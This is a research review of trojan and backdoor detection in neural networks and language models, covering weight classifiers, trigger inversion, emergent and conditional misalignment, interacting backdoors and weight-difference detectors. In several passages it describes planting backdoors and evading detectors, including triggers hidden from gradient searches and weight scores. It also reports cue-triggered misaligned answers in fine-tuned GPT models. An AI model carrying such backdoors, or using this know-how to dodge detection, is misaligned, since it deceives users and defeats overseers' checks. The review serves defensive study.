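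The published detectors all run the network. One, for example, trains a classifier on the network's answers to chosen inputs. The attackers therefore learned to hide a trojan from behavioural tests, but not from a classifier trained on the weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. But the attackers had to commit to a method before the winning detectors existed. An attacker who knew about those detectors could have tried to evade them.

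Huster and colleagues tested linear weight classification on the same competition's labelled networks, holding some back for testing.

| Dataset and architecture | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

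Since sorting discards the position of every weight, the trojaned networks must have differed in the overall distribution of their weights.

### The trojan or the training recipe

The high scores may also come from how the organisers made the networks. Huster and colleagues write that all the networks in the challenge started from random weights. But the organisers say that each trojaned network started from a clean one and then went through a second stage of training, with penalties for differing from clean networks. They don't mention a matching second stage for the clean networks. Extra training could shift layer statistics, so a classifier could have detected that training or the effect of the penalties instead of the trojan. It would then also have flagged a network that went through the same procedure without a trigger.

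An experiment by Huster and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST provides better evidence. They trained 400 networks from random weights, some clean and some trojaned with either a checkerboard pattern or a faint watermark as the trigger. The clean and trojaned networks had the same accuracy on clean images to two decimal places, and both triggers worked essentially every time. They then trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using different clean networks for each step.

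| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the detector worked well on a trigger that none of its training networks had. It must therefore have used something that the two kinds of trojan share, which supports the view that trojans leave a general mark. However, both kinds of trojaned network were also trained with false labels, and probably with a larger target class, either of which could change the distribution of weights even without a trigger.

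Training networks with the attacker's labels but no trigger would test this too. Studies of the decision boundary lack that control, and it would take little compute on networks as small as these.

The AUC of linear weight classification fell from 0.96 in round 10 of TrojAI to 0.52 in round 13, although both rounds tested object detectors. In round 13, the test networks differed from the training networks in both their triggers and their general distribution. The team behind the best trigger-inversion method pointed out that round 10 used only two architectures and one dataset, which favours classifiers trained on example networks, while round 13 was more varied. The Fashion-MNIST result suggests that a new trigger alone needn't defeat the detector, but so much changed at once in round 13 that the cause can't be isolated. Weight statistics still achieved an AUC of 0.75 in round 13, so some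 of the difference between clean and trojaned networks carried over.

Reese and colleagues found the same problem when they tested detectors from three earlier image-classification rounds, including some that weren't based on weights. They ran each round's detectors on the networks from the other two. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. The team that included Purdue University's trigger-inversion researchers did better. Some of its round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 and moderately well on round 3. Detectors often did better on their training networks than on unseen ones from the same round, another sign that they had learned details of particular networks.

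A benchmark can cover only a tiny part of what a defender might encounter. In round 4, the organisers' adjustable settings allowed about 900 million different models, and Reese and colleagues could analyse about 300. They also warn that ordinary compression, such as removing weights or storing them less precisely, can alter the weights in ways that imitate or hide a trojan.

Sorting made little difference for the reinforcement-learning networks in rounds 14 and 16. Huster and colleagues obtained an AUC of 1.00 in round 14 with or without it, and in round 16 they obtained 0.89 without it and 0.87 with it. This is harder to explain, because these networks started from random weights, so the classifier should have needed sorting. It may have relied on weights whose order is fixed, such as those in the output layer, where each neuron stands for a particular action.

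It's also unclear how much the position of a weight matters in fine-tuned networks. In round 11, sorting made no difference to the AUC on the competition's test server, but in a breakdown by architecture it reduced the AUC for ResNets from 1.00 to 0.80. A detector from the research institute SRI International, which used histograms of weights and ignored the order of both neurons and layers, had an AUC of only 0.68 in the same round. This suggests that much of the information is in where the weights changed, although the SRI researchers say that ignoring the order of layers may have been a mistake.

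### Spare capacity

When the team at the International Computer Science Institute kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, its weight-based detector became less accurate as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A small network that needs most of its weights for its normal task has to change some of them a lot to learn a trigger, while a large network can spread the trojan over many small weight changes that add up to a strong response. If they are right, a trojan should be hardest to find when a large network performs an easy task.

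However, the researchers mention two other possible causes. Larger networks give the detector more features to choose from, so it needs more training networks to avoid overfitting. The networks differed in architecture as well as size, and trojans may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

A calculation shows why the first of these matters. Suppose a trojan has to raise a score by a fixed amount and does so by changing n weights equally. Each weight then changes by an amount proportional to 1/n. The same weights vary between clean networks, and with the usual random initialization, this variation shrinks only as 1/√n. In a larger network, the change in any single weight is therefore smaller relative to the ordinary variation. But there are also more weights to combine, and the two effects cancel exactly. The table gives the AUCs for a trojan whose combined effect is three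 times the ordinary variation, assuming the weights vary independently and are normally distributed.

| Weights that share the trojan | AUC from one weight | AUC from all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

In this example, a defender who knew how the trojan moves each weight could detect it equally well in a network of any size. But the defender has to learn this from example networks, and a detector that chooses weights one at a time can easily pick uninformative ones by chance. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned networks, chance typically moves the AUC of an uninformative weight about 0.08 away from 0.5. Among ten million such weights, the best thousand would seem to separate the training networks with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. The fall in accuracy with size may therefore be due to a shortage of example networks as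 much as to the trojan being better hidden in larger networks.

TrojAI's round 9, on text, provides some evidence for both explanations. It had only about 23 training networks for each of its nine combinations of task and architecture, and many of Huster and colleagues' classifiers did poorly. Adding the round's test networks made the training set about four times as large, and every classifier then had an AUC of at least 0.6 on the remaining networks, with an average of 0.77. In question answering, the hardest task for the detector, the classifiers still did better on the simpler language models Electra and DistilBERT than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues take this as support for the spare-capacity explanation, but these models differ in more than their capacity.

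The Trojan Detection Challenge offers a closer comparison, because its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks had the same architecture. Without sorting, the AUC was 0.71 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and should leave less spare capacity. This fits the explanation, although sorting removed the difference. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, however, a detector that trained on watermarks and used sorting detected checkerboard trojans better in the convolutional networks than in the fully connected ones, even though the convolutional networks had higher capacity.

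Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make trojans easier to spot by using models no larger than the task requires, but they didn't test this. It would also be difficult to do with large general-purpose models, because their developers can't list in advance every task the models will need capacity for.

### Measuring how much of a network is in use

Reese and colleagues also describe attempts to measure spare capacity directly. For each input, they record which neurons in a layer have a positive output. This pattern of ones and zeros is the layer's state. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible states, and they count how often inputs of each class produce each one. Their measure of inefficiency simplifies to

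log₂(2ⁿ/m) − H,

where m is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the states for one class, in bits. With eight neurons and two classes, the first term is 7. If the inputs of a class produce 16 states equally often, H is 4 and the inefficiency is 3. If they produce 32 states, the inefficiency falls to 2, because the class uses more of the layer.

The researchers applied this to small networks that separated blue points from orange points on a flat surface. The trojan was a small area of training points labeled orange inside the blue region. They compared networks trained with and without the trojan, using data that didn't contain it. The trojan lowered the inefficiency for blue points by more than 0.45 and raised it for orange points by more than 0.70. When they made the trojan 2.25 times as large, the differences grew by about the same factor.

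These changes appeared on clean data, which fits the view that a trojan affects the whole network. But retraining the same network from new random weights typically changed its inefficiency by up to about 0.46. The difference for blue points with the smaller trojan may therefore be no larger than the usual difference between clean networks. In a harder task, where the two colours formed interlocking spirals, the trojan changed the inefficiency by only about 0.03. If spare capacity hides trojans, the trojan should have been easier to detect in the harder task. But this isn't a fair test, because the spiral trojan was also more complicated, with four areas in each colour.

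They used related measures on four large ResNet traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI and found levels of use in the three trojaned networks that didn't occur in the clean one. A single clean network can't show how much clean networks vary. Some measurements used triggered images, and one trigger was a photographic filter that reduces the range of colours. Images filtered this way can produce fewer states in a layer because they are less varied, whatever the trojan did to the network.

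### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models. They say it becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where signatures are no longer statistically significant. They think trigger inversion was probably the most successful approach in the programme, especially in later rounds with larger models.

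Trigger inversion did much better than linear weight classification in round 13, where the networks changed between training and testing. It searches each network separately, so it depends less on having seen similar ones. But in round 11, linear weight classification had an AUC of 0.99, and the best listed trigger-inversion result was 0.86. The advantage of trigger inversion in these rounds therefore seems to come at least partly from working on unfamiliar networks, which is hard to separate from the effect of size.

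The category of trigger inversion is also broad. It includes the method from SRI International that earned the perfect scores in both reinforcement-learning rounds. SRI measured how small changes to the agent's observations affected its choices, then trained a classifier on those measurements. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explicitly search for a trigger. The comparison is therefore between methods that run the model and methods that don't.

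There is no direct comparison for large language models. In TrojAI's first language-model round, the BAIT method achieved an AUC of 1.00. BAIT searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the beginning of that text and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to what follows. The chapter on weight analysis gives no results for this round, so the claim that weight analysis fails on the largest models is extrapolated from smaller ones.

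Trigger inversion can fail too. Researchers at Indiana University found that a trojaned network's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which helps a gradient-based search find the trigger. This fits the smoothness that Grosse and colleagues measured. The Indiana team then designed a way to plant trojans that makes the output change faster, and reported that it defeats gradient-based searches without weakening the trojan.

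Weight analysis is also faster than trigger inversion. Once trained, the weight-statistics detector processed all the test models in under an hour in most rounds, although round 13 took about 34 hours. Existing trigger-inversion tools took an average of 50 hours for a single model in round 10, where the limit was ten minutes, so the Purdue team had to develop a faster search. But trigger inversion produces a pattern that a defender can test, while weight analysis gives only a probability. One of the TrojAI teams therefore suggests screening models by their weights and using trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones, though this would miss any trojan spread too thinly across the weights for the screening to detect.

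## Whether a trojan changes how the network generalises and what it learns next

A detector based on weights can show that trojaned networks differ from clean ones, but not whether they respond differently to inputs for which their training data did not determine the output, or learn differently when training continues.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, argue that a network in which an attacker has planted one trigger also responds to many others, so anyone who has the network can control it.

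When researchers search an ordinary network for a change that alters its answer, the result usually looks like noise to a person. Sun and colleagues therefore made the network more robust before searching. They used denoised smoothing, which adds random noise δ to an image x, cleans the result with a denoising network D, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(D(x + δ)) = c],

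where f is the original network. It takes a larger and more visible change to alter the answer of g. In trojaned networks, these changes contained patches of dense, saturated colour. A person picked out a patch and made a new trigger from it, either by cropping it or by filling a square with one of its colours. Sun and colleagues then pasted the new trigger onto other test images. They needed neither the planted trigger nor the training data.

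The table shows success rates for networks trained on two or five classes of ImageNet photographs. The hidden-trigger attack conceals the trigger in the poisoned images, and the clean-label attack leaves the correct labels in place.

| Attack | Classes | Planted trigger | New trigger | Random crop from the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
| *BadNets* | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
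| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The new triggers beat the planted ones in every case, although some gaps are small. The test sets had only 50 images for two classes and 200 for five, and for the five-class *BadNets* network the table gives the best of several new triggers. The gap between the new triggers and the random crops is much too large for small test sets or the choice of the best trigger to explain.

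Sun and colleagues also ran the search on clean networks. They saw no obvious pattern until they tripled the size of the permitted change, and the patches they then extracted caused few errors. In a user study, 15 people with a basic knowledge of machine learning judged whether classifiers from an early TrojAI round were trojaned. The five who used this method were right 89% of the time. Their triggers worked on 97% of images for trojaned classifiers and 6% for clean ones.

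Clean networks also have such patterns, which Tao and colleagues found by direct optimisation. But the user study shows that unplanted triggers are much easier to find in trojaned networks, at least with this method and for patch triggers.

### Why the new triggers work

The new triggers often resembled the old one. When Sun and colleagues trained networks with triggers of different colours, the new triggers they found mostly had colours related to the original's, except when the original was random noise. The network seems to have learned a looser rule than the attacker intended, such as "a patch in these colours means aeroplane". Nothing in the training data contradicts this rule, because the data contain no correctly labelled images with a similar patch.

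The way Sun and colleagues trained the networks may also help explain why other patches can work as well as the planted trigger, or better. For the *BadNets* and hidden-trigger attacks, they took a pretrained network and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data, so the trojan could not have changed the internal features. The last layer can only learn to favour the target class when the features move in a certain direction, so any patch that moves them far enough in that direction will work. For example, a patch that changes the features twice as much as the planted trigger, but at 60 degrees to the learned direction, has the same effect as a planted trigger that points straight along it, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. A patch that changes the features even more at the same angle will work better than the planted trigger.

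These networks therefore generalised differently from clean ones even though their features were the same. This experiment cannot establish that they are "fundamentally broken", as the title claims, because a single rule in the last layer, triggered by more patterns than the attacker intended, would be enough to produce most of the results.

In one case, the patches that worked are harder to explain as approximate copies of the planted trigger. Sun and colleagues trained a network to distinguish pandas from aeroplanes and used a black-and-white trigger, whose colours are also typical of pandas. The search produced no distinct patches of colour, but two noisy patches that looked nothing like the trigger worked on 88.6% and 83.0% of images, compared with 75.8% for the trigger itself. But with only two classes, a patch might make the network classify an image as an aeroplane just by looking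 unlike a panda. Comparing the results with those from a clean network trained on the same two classes would show how much of the success comes from this.

The method also worked well on classifiers from four TrojAI rounds, though average success rates fell from 98.8% in the earliest round to 82.2% in the latest. Sun and colleagues didn't know which triggers had been planted in these classifiers, so they couldn't tell how many of their patches were versions of those triggers. TrojAI's own researchers also searched for patches and found no general weakness in trojaned models, which supports the view that these models learn a rule that extends only to patterns similar to the trigger.

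### Cues that act as triggers in language models

When a language model is trained on poisoned data, both the trigger and the behaviour can generalise beyond the poisoned examples. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or dishonest answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the training data also includes harmless examples.

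In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The recipes for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. The researchers then asked general questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version with a maritime theme. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of three questions that the researchers highlight. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when they mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

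No training example linked fishing trips to bad advice. The model extended the cue from fish recipes to the sea in general, and the behaviour from poisonous recipes to other kinds of harm. The rates are low compared with those of deliberately planted trojans, but the matched questions make it unlikely that the model had become worse overall. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test with no maritime content.

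The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. They tested each model with and without a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The prompt told the model to write its answer as text inside Python code. Without it, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With it, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3% at 90% insecure code, and 22.3% and 31.2% at only 20%.

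Models trained on insecure code alone misbehave without any cue, so the models appear to have learned from the harmless conversations when not to misbehave. Clean images in a poisoned dataset similarly stop the network from giving the target answer to every input. How far a trojan spreads may therefore depend heavily on which contrasting examples the training data contain. But the effect isn't simple dilution, because on some questions the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share increased.

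Further training on harmless data reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when it received the coding instruction, while the original model gave none.

In another experiment, the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. GPT-4.1 then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar explanation about teaching. Control models trained to answer coding requests with secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the wording of the test question is enough to produce the effect. The effect also depends on the model, since it was almost absent in GPT-4o.

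In the other experiment, every training example had a system prompt that described the model as malicious. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to link the model's bad behaviour to the prompt. It reduced misalignment in ordinary tests, but harmless system prompts with instructions to be truthful or direct could bring misalignment back. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained to write secure code. The secure-code model is a less complete control because it was trained without the malicious prompt. Training on secure code with that prompt would show whether the prompt and the insecure code are both necessary for the effect.

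*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) also found that a trojaned model had learned an abstract rule that applied to new text, instead of memorising its training examples.

### Learning further trojans

None of this establishes whether a trojan changes what a network learns next. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) claim that a language model with trojans learns new ones more easily than a clean model does. They propose to detect trojans by planting another one in the model and comparing its loss with a clean model's.

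To test this, they planted nine trojans in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They then fine-tuned this model and a clean one to learn a tenth trojan, and compared their losses. The loss is low when a model assigns a high probability to the reply given in the training example. The trojaned model started with a much lower loss, but the two losses were similar within the first 20 training steps.

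Rachapudi and colleagues considered the objection that the gap only reflects the difference between nine trojans and none. They repeated the comparison with different numbers of existing trojans, from one upwards, and found that the gap stayed about the same. This shows that the effect doesn't require many trojans, but it could still come from extra training rather than from the trojan itself, because even a model with one trojan has had training that the clean model has not.

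The new trojan and the existing ones also came from two parts of the same dataset. If their replies were similar in style, the trojaned model could have started with a lower loss because it already gave such replies a higher probability. For example, if the clean model gives each word of the new reply a probability of 2% and the trojaned model gives it 10%, their losses per word are 3.9 (−log 0.02) and 2.3 (−log 0.10) before either model has learned anything about the new trigger. A single trojan might be enough to teach the style, which would also explain why adding more made little difference.

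The loss curves are another reason for doubt. If the trojaned model learned new trojans more easily, its loss should fall faster than the clean model's. Instead, the clean model's loss started higher and fell faster, catching up within a few steps. The trojaned model's advantage is better described as a lower starting loss than as a greater ability to learn.

A defender who has a clean copy of the model could still use the head start to detect a trojan. But they would need to test the detector on models with harmless fine-tuning on unusual text, since it might flag those too.

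### New trojans that take over old triggers

A new trojan can also change how a model responds to an old trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, that contained one trojan and planted two more with different triggers. They plotted the model's internal state at the last word of each input. In the final layer, inputs with the old trigger lay close to those with the new triggers and away from ordinary inputs. The pattern was more complicated in an intermediate layer.

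Lin and colleagues argue that training on the new trojans overwrites the old trojan's answer, so that all the triggers produce similar replies. Another possible explanation is that the model already had a general mechanism for trojans and the new ones joined it. The final layer determines the model's next word, so inputs that lead to the same reply should look similar there even if the model reached that reply in different ways. The more varied pattern in the intermediate layer is consistent with Lin and colleagues' explanation.

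Overwriting still needs an explanation, because the new training data did not contain the old trigger. The model may give the new reply to the old trigger because it was once a trigger, or it may have learned to give that reply to any strange phrase. Lin and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by testing phrases that had never been triggers. If those phrases also produced the new reply, overwriting would be another example of a trigger generalising too broadly, and the old trojan would have contributed little to it.

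Lin and colleagues use overwriting as a defence. They plant trojans whose triggers they know, add a penalty that draws the internal states for those triggers together, and then train the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear. In their tests on fine-tuned trojans, this reduced the average success rate of unknown trojans to between 3% and 6% in three models, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left average rates of 41% to 90%. Rachapudi and colleagues tested the method on their own trojans and found higher remaining success rates of 13% to 27%.

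### Removing one trojan and losing others

The most detailed study of how trojans interact is by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They worked with six language models from three families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and aimed to give each model eight trojans. Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The trojans formed four pairs according to what they made the model do:

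- switch to French or German
- describe something positive or negative
- write one of two fixed sentences
- write only in capitals or only in lower case.

The researchers then removed each trojan separately, starting each time from the model with all its trojans. They trained the model on ordinary web text, adding that trojan's trigger to 1% of the examples but keeping the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Training lasted 20 steps of 1,024 examples each, so the trigger appeared only about 200 times. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers.

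In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trojan also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the trojans that changed capitalisation. Removing one of the fixed-sentence trojans left the French trojan almost intact. Most of these effects worked in both directions. For example, removing the French trojan also weakened the capitalisation trojans. The exception was the fixed-sentence trojans, which survived the removal of the other kinds, although removing them somewhat weakened some of the others. The control run had no effect on any trojan, so ordinary forgetting during further training can't explain the results.

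Removing one trojan could also weaken another planted at a different time. The developers of Gaperon, one of the model families, had deliberately included French and German trojans in its original training data, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language trojan removed the other and weakened the later trojan that produced lower-case text. Removing the lower-case trojan weakened both language trojans.

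Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared form of the triggers may explain part of this. A model that learns to ignore one string of three rare words may learn to ignore others. But the fixed-sentence trojans had triggers of the same form and mostly survived, so the shared form can't be the whole explanation unless those trojans were harder to remove. The behaviour a trojan produces also seems to matter. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon in which the language triggers used many of the same parts of the network that normally determine the language of a reply. If trojans use such parts, removing one trojan could disable another that relies on the same parts.

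### How the activations changed

To investigate this, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the network's activations. For a removal i and a component ℓ of the network, they computed the average change

dᵢ(ℓ) = average of [1 − cos(h₀(ℓ), hᵢ(ℓ))],

where h₀(ℓ) and hᵢ(ℓ) are the component's activations before and after the removal, at the last word of an input that ends with a trigger. They then compared two removals by adding up the differences over all components:

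distance between i and j = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|.

For the French trigger, for example, they compared the changes made by removing the German trojan with those made by removing the French trojan. The smaller the distance between the two sets of changes, the less often the French trojan still worked. The average rank correlation between this distance and the remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The relationship looked like a threshold, with a trojan working until the distance fell below a certain value and then stopping quite suddenly.

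These correlations are high partly because of how the measure works. If removing the German trojan also stops the model from answering in French, its activations after the French trigger will probably return close to normal, as they do when the French trojan is removed directly. The smaller distance may then result from losing the French trojan instead of explaining the loss. A stronger test would use the distance early in training to predict which trojans will fail later.

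The measure also records how much each component changed but not in which direction. If one removal moves an activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another moves it to (0, −1), both changes have a cosine distance of 1, so they count as identical. Bouger and colleagues describe the measure as an indirect measure of similarity, and say that two removals can score as similar without producing the same activations.

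The experiment is good evidence that several trojans in one model can depend on each other, which would be surprising if each were a separate rule stored in its own part of the network. It doesn't show that a trojan changes how the model learns ordinary tasks.

### Separating the trojan from the fine-tuning

Most of these models became trojaned through training on narrow and unusual data, which could have effects of its own. The secure-code models are a useful control because they were trained on the same coding requests as the insecure-code models, but with different replies. For the teaching prompts, this comparison rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. The studies of later learning need an equally close comparison.

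To test the claim in *BackFlush*, researchers could train three copies of one clean model. The first would learn some trojans. The second would learn the same replies, but after randomly chosen prompts, so that no trigger predicts them. The third would train for equally long on ordinary text. All three copies and the original would then learn the same new trojan, with a reply unlike the earlier ones.

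If the copy that learned the replies without triggers had the same head start as the trojaned copy, the trojan would not be responsible. If only the trojaned copy learned faster, and its advantage lasted beyond the first few steps, that would be evidence that learning one trigger makes it easier to learn another. The experiment should also train the models on a harmless task in which an unusual phrase calls for a particular reply. If the trojaned copy learned this task faster too, that would suggest it had become better at learning rules of the form "when this phrase appears, do that", whether or not they are malicious.

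The experiments on the shared removal of trojans lack a comparison run in which the model learns to ignore three rare words that were never a trigger. If that also disabled the French trojan, the model would have learned to ignore strange phrases in general. *BackFlush* gives some reason to expect this kind of effect, because its defence doesn't use triggers. It trains the model on science questions that have no obvious connection to the existing trojans, then makes it unlearn the questions, which reduced the trojans' success rate from above 90% to about 1%.

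Researchers would also have to repeat these comparisons from several starting points. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of a model, saved at different stages of its original training, were fine-tuned in the same way on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. If a trojaned model and a clean one come from different stages, a difference in what they learn next may have nothing to do with the trojan.

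## Trojans in language models, and hidden behaviour that nobody inserted

Removing one trojan from a language model can disable others, which suggests that trojans share parts of the network. If the model's ordinary behaviour also uses those parts, a detector that searches the network for something foreign may find little.

### Triggers that use the normal language circuits

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for such shared parts in the Gaperon models, using the French and German trojans from the models' original training. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words in an English text. The researchers studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

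They found the important heads with a technique called activation patching. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, made of other Latin words that split into the same number of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). They then repeated the run with one change, replacing the output of a single head with its average output after the real trigger. The effect of that head is

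Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. If the replacement raises the probability of y from 0.1% to 1%, for example, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3.

The researchers used the same technique to find the heads that normally control the output language, leaving out the triggers and taking the replacement from passages written in the other language. They then used the Jaccard index to compare the ten heads with the largest effects in each test. This index is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of ten that share X heads have an index of X/(20 − X).

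Across model sizes and languages, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random sets of ten would usually share none. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, relied on many of the same heads as French and German, so the trojans didn't create these heads. The two triggers also shared heads: three of ten in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. This fits Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one of Gaperon's language trojans also removed the other.

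Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming new ones. However, part of the overlap follows from the behaviour they studied, because the models already had heads for writing French and any trigger that produces French would probably act through them. The test also ranks heads by their effect on the French continuation, which favours heads that control the output over any that recognise the trigger. Information about the trigger formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, while in the 8-billion-parameter model most of the important heads were in the last third. A trojan could therefore have a small component of its own that recognises the trigger and use existing components to produce the French.

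Lasnier and colleagues also switched off the shared heads. This made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage, but it made no significant difference for French in the two larger models. They attribute the French result to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which may have given the models several routes to French output. The French trojan may therefore not need the shared heads, even though they carry its trigger's signal.

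The overlap is a problem for detectors that look for unusual internal activity. In the head with the most overlap, the average output after a trigger resembled the output after ordinary text in the same language, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 in five of the six comparisons (the other was 0.13). A detector that only checks whether activity looks normal might therefore accept the triggered activity as normal French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads that control known behaviours, because activity that looks like normal French is still suspicious in the middle of an English passage. But this requires choosing in advance which behaviours to monitor, and the study covered only harmless changes of language. It is still unknown whether harmful trojans reuse existing components in the same way.

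### Triggers that show in the weight changes

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found that fine-tuning can leave a trace of the trigger in the model's weights. Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the question suggested a wrong answer. In the trojaned models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the question made the model agree with the suggestion. The training data also contained decoys, similar phrases followed by correct answers, so a method for finding the trigger couldn't succeed just by noticing that some opening phrase was special.

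The method asks how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. For token k, it computes

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model, and x(k) is the input that the matrix normally receives when the model reads token k. The average covers the matrices that receive the token's representation at one point in the network.

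These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning always acts more strongly on some tokens than on others. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean models. Suppose a common word scores 5.0 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while "ledger" scores 1.2, with a clean mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The common word has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, and the z of "ledger" is 6. (These numbers are invented.) The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and reports the token that ranks first, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

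The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about half a dozen clean models fine-tuned from the same base, though these can come from a different task. The defender doesn't need examples of the trojan and never runs the suspect model, but does run the base model once to find the typical inputs x(k).

Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar trained several copies with each trigger phrase, so the 14 models had only six phrases. The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar counts separately because they had learned the ordinary task poorly. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would almost never be part of the trigger.

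The method has two serious weaknesses against a deliberate attacker. It examines only the early layers, so it can miss a trojan whose changes lie elsewhere. An attacker who knows how the score works can also hide the trigger from it without making the trojan less reliable or the model less accurate. In Khilar's tests of this attack, the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, but no longer in the combined ranking.

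The trace is also not the trojan's mechanism. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method uses, the trojan still worked 97% of the time. The method also identified the trigger in one model that had lost its trojan. A defender can still use the result, since deleting the identified token from prompts cut the attack success rate in six models from 100% to 5% on average.

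All the models in the main tests had half a billion parameters or fewer, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, so a detector that works on small models may not work on large ones.

### Planting during pretraining or fine-tuning

One explanation for the contrast is that a trigger planted during pretraining (a language model's long initial training on general text) becomes part of the mechanisms the model normally uses, while one planted during fine-tuning remains an addition to them. The two studies don't establish this, because Lasnier and colleagues compared activity within one model, while Khilar compared the weights of different models. The same trojan could use existing attention heads to produce its output and still leave a detectable change in the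 weights that process the trigger. Both studies also found signs of the trigger in early layers.

A pretrained model already has heads that control its output language, so a trojan added by fine-tuning only needs to activate them. A trojan planted during pretraining develops alongside those heads, so it may have more opportunity to form its own components.

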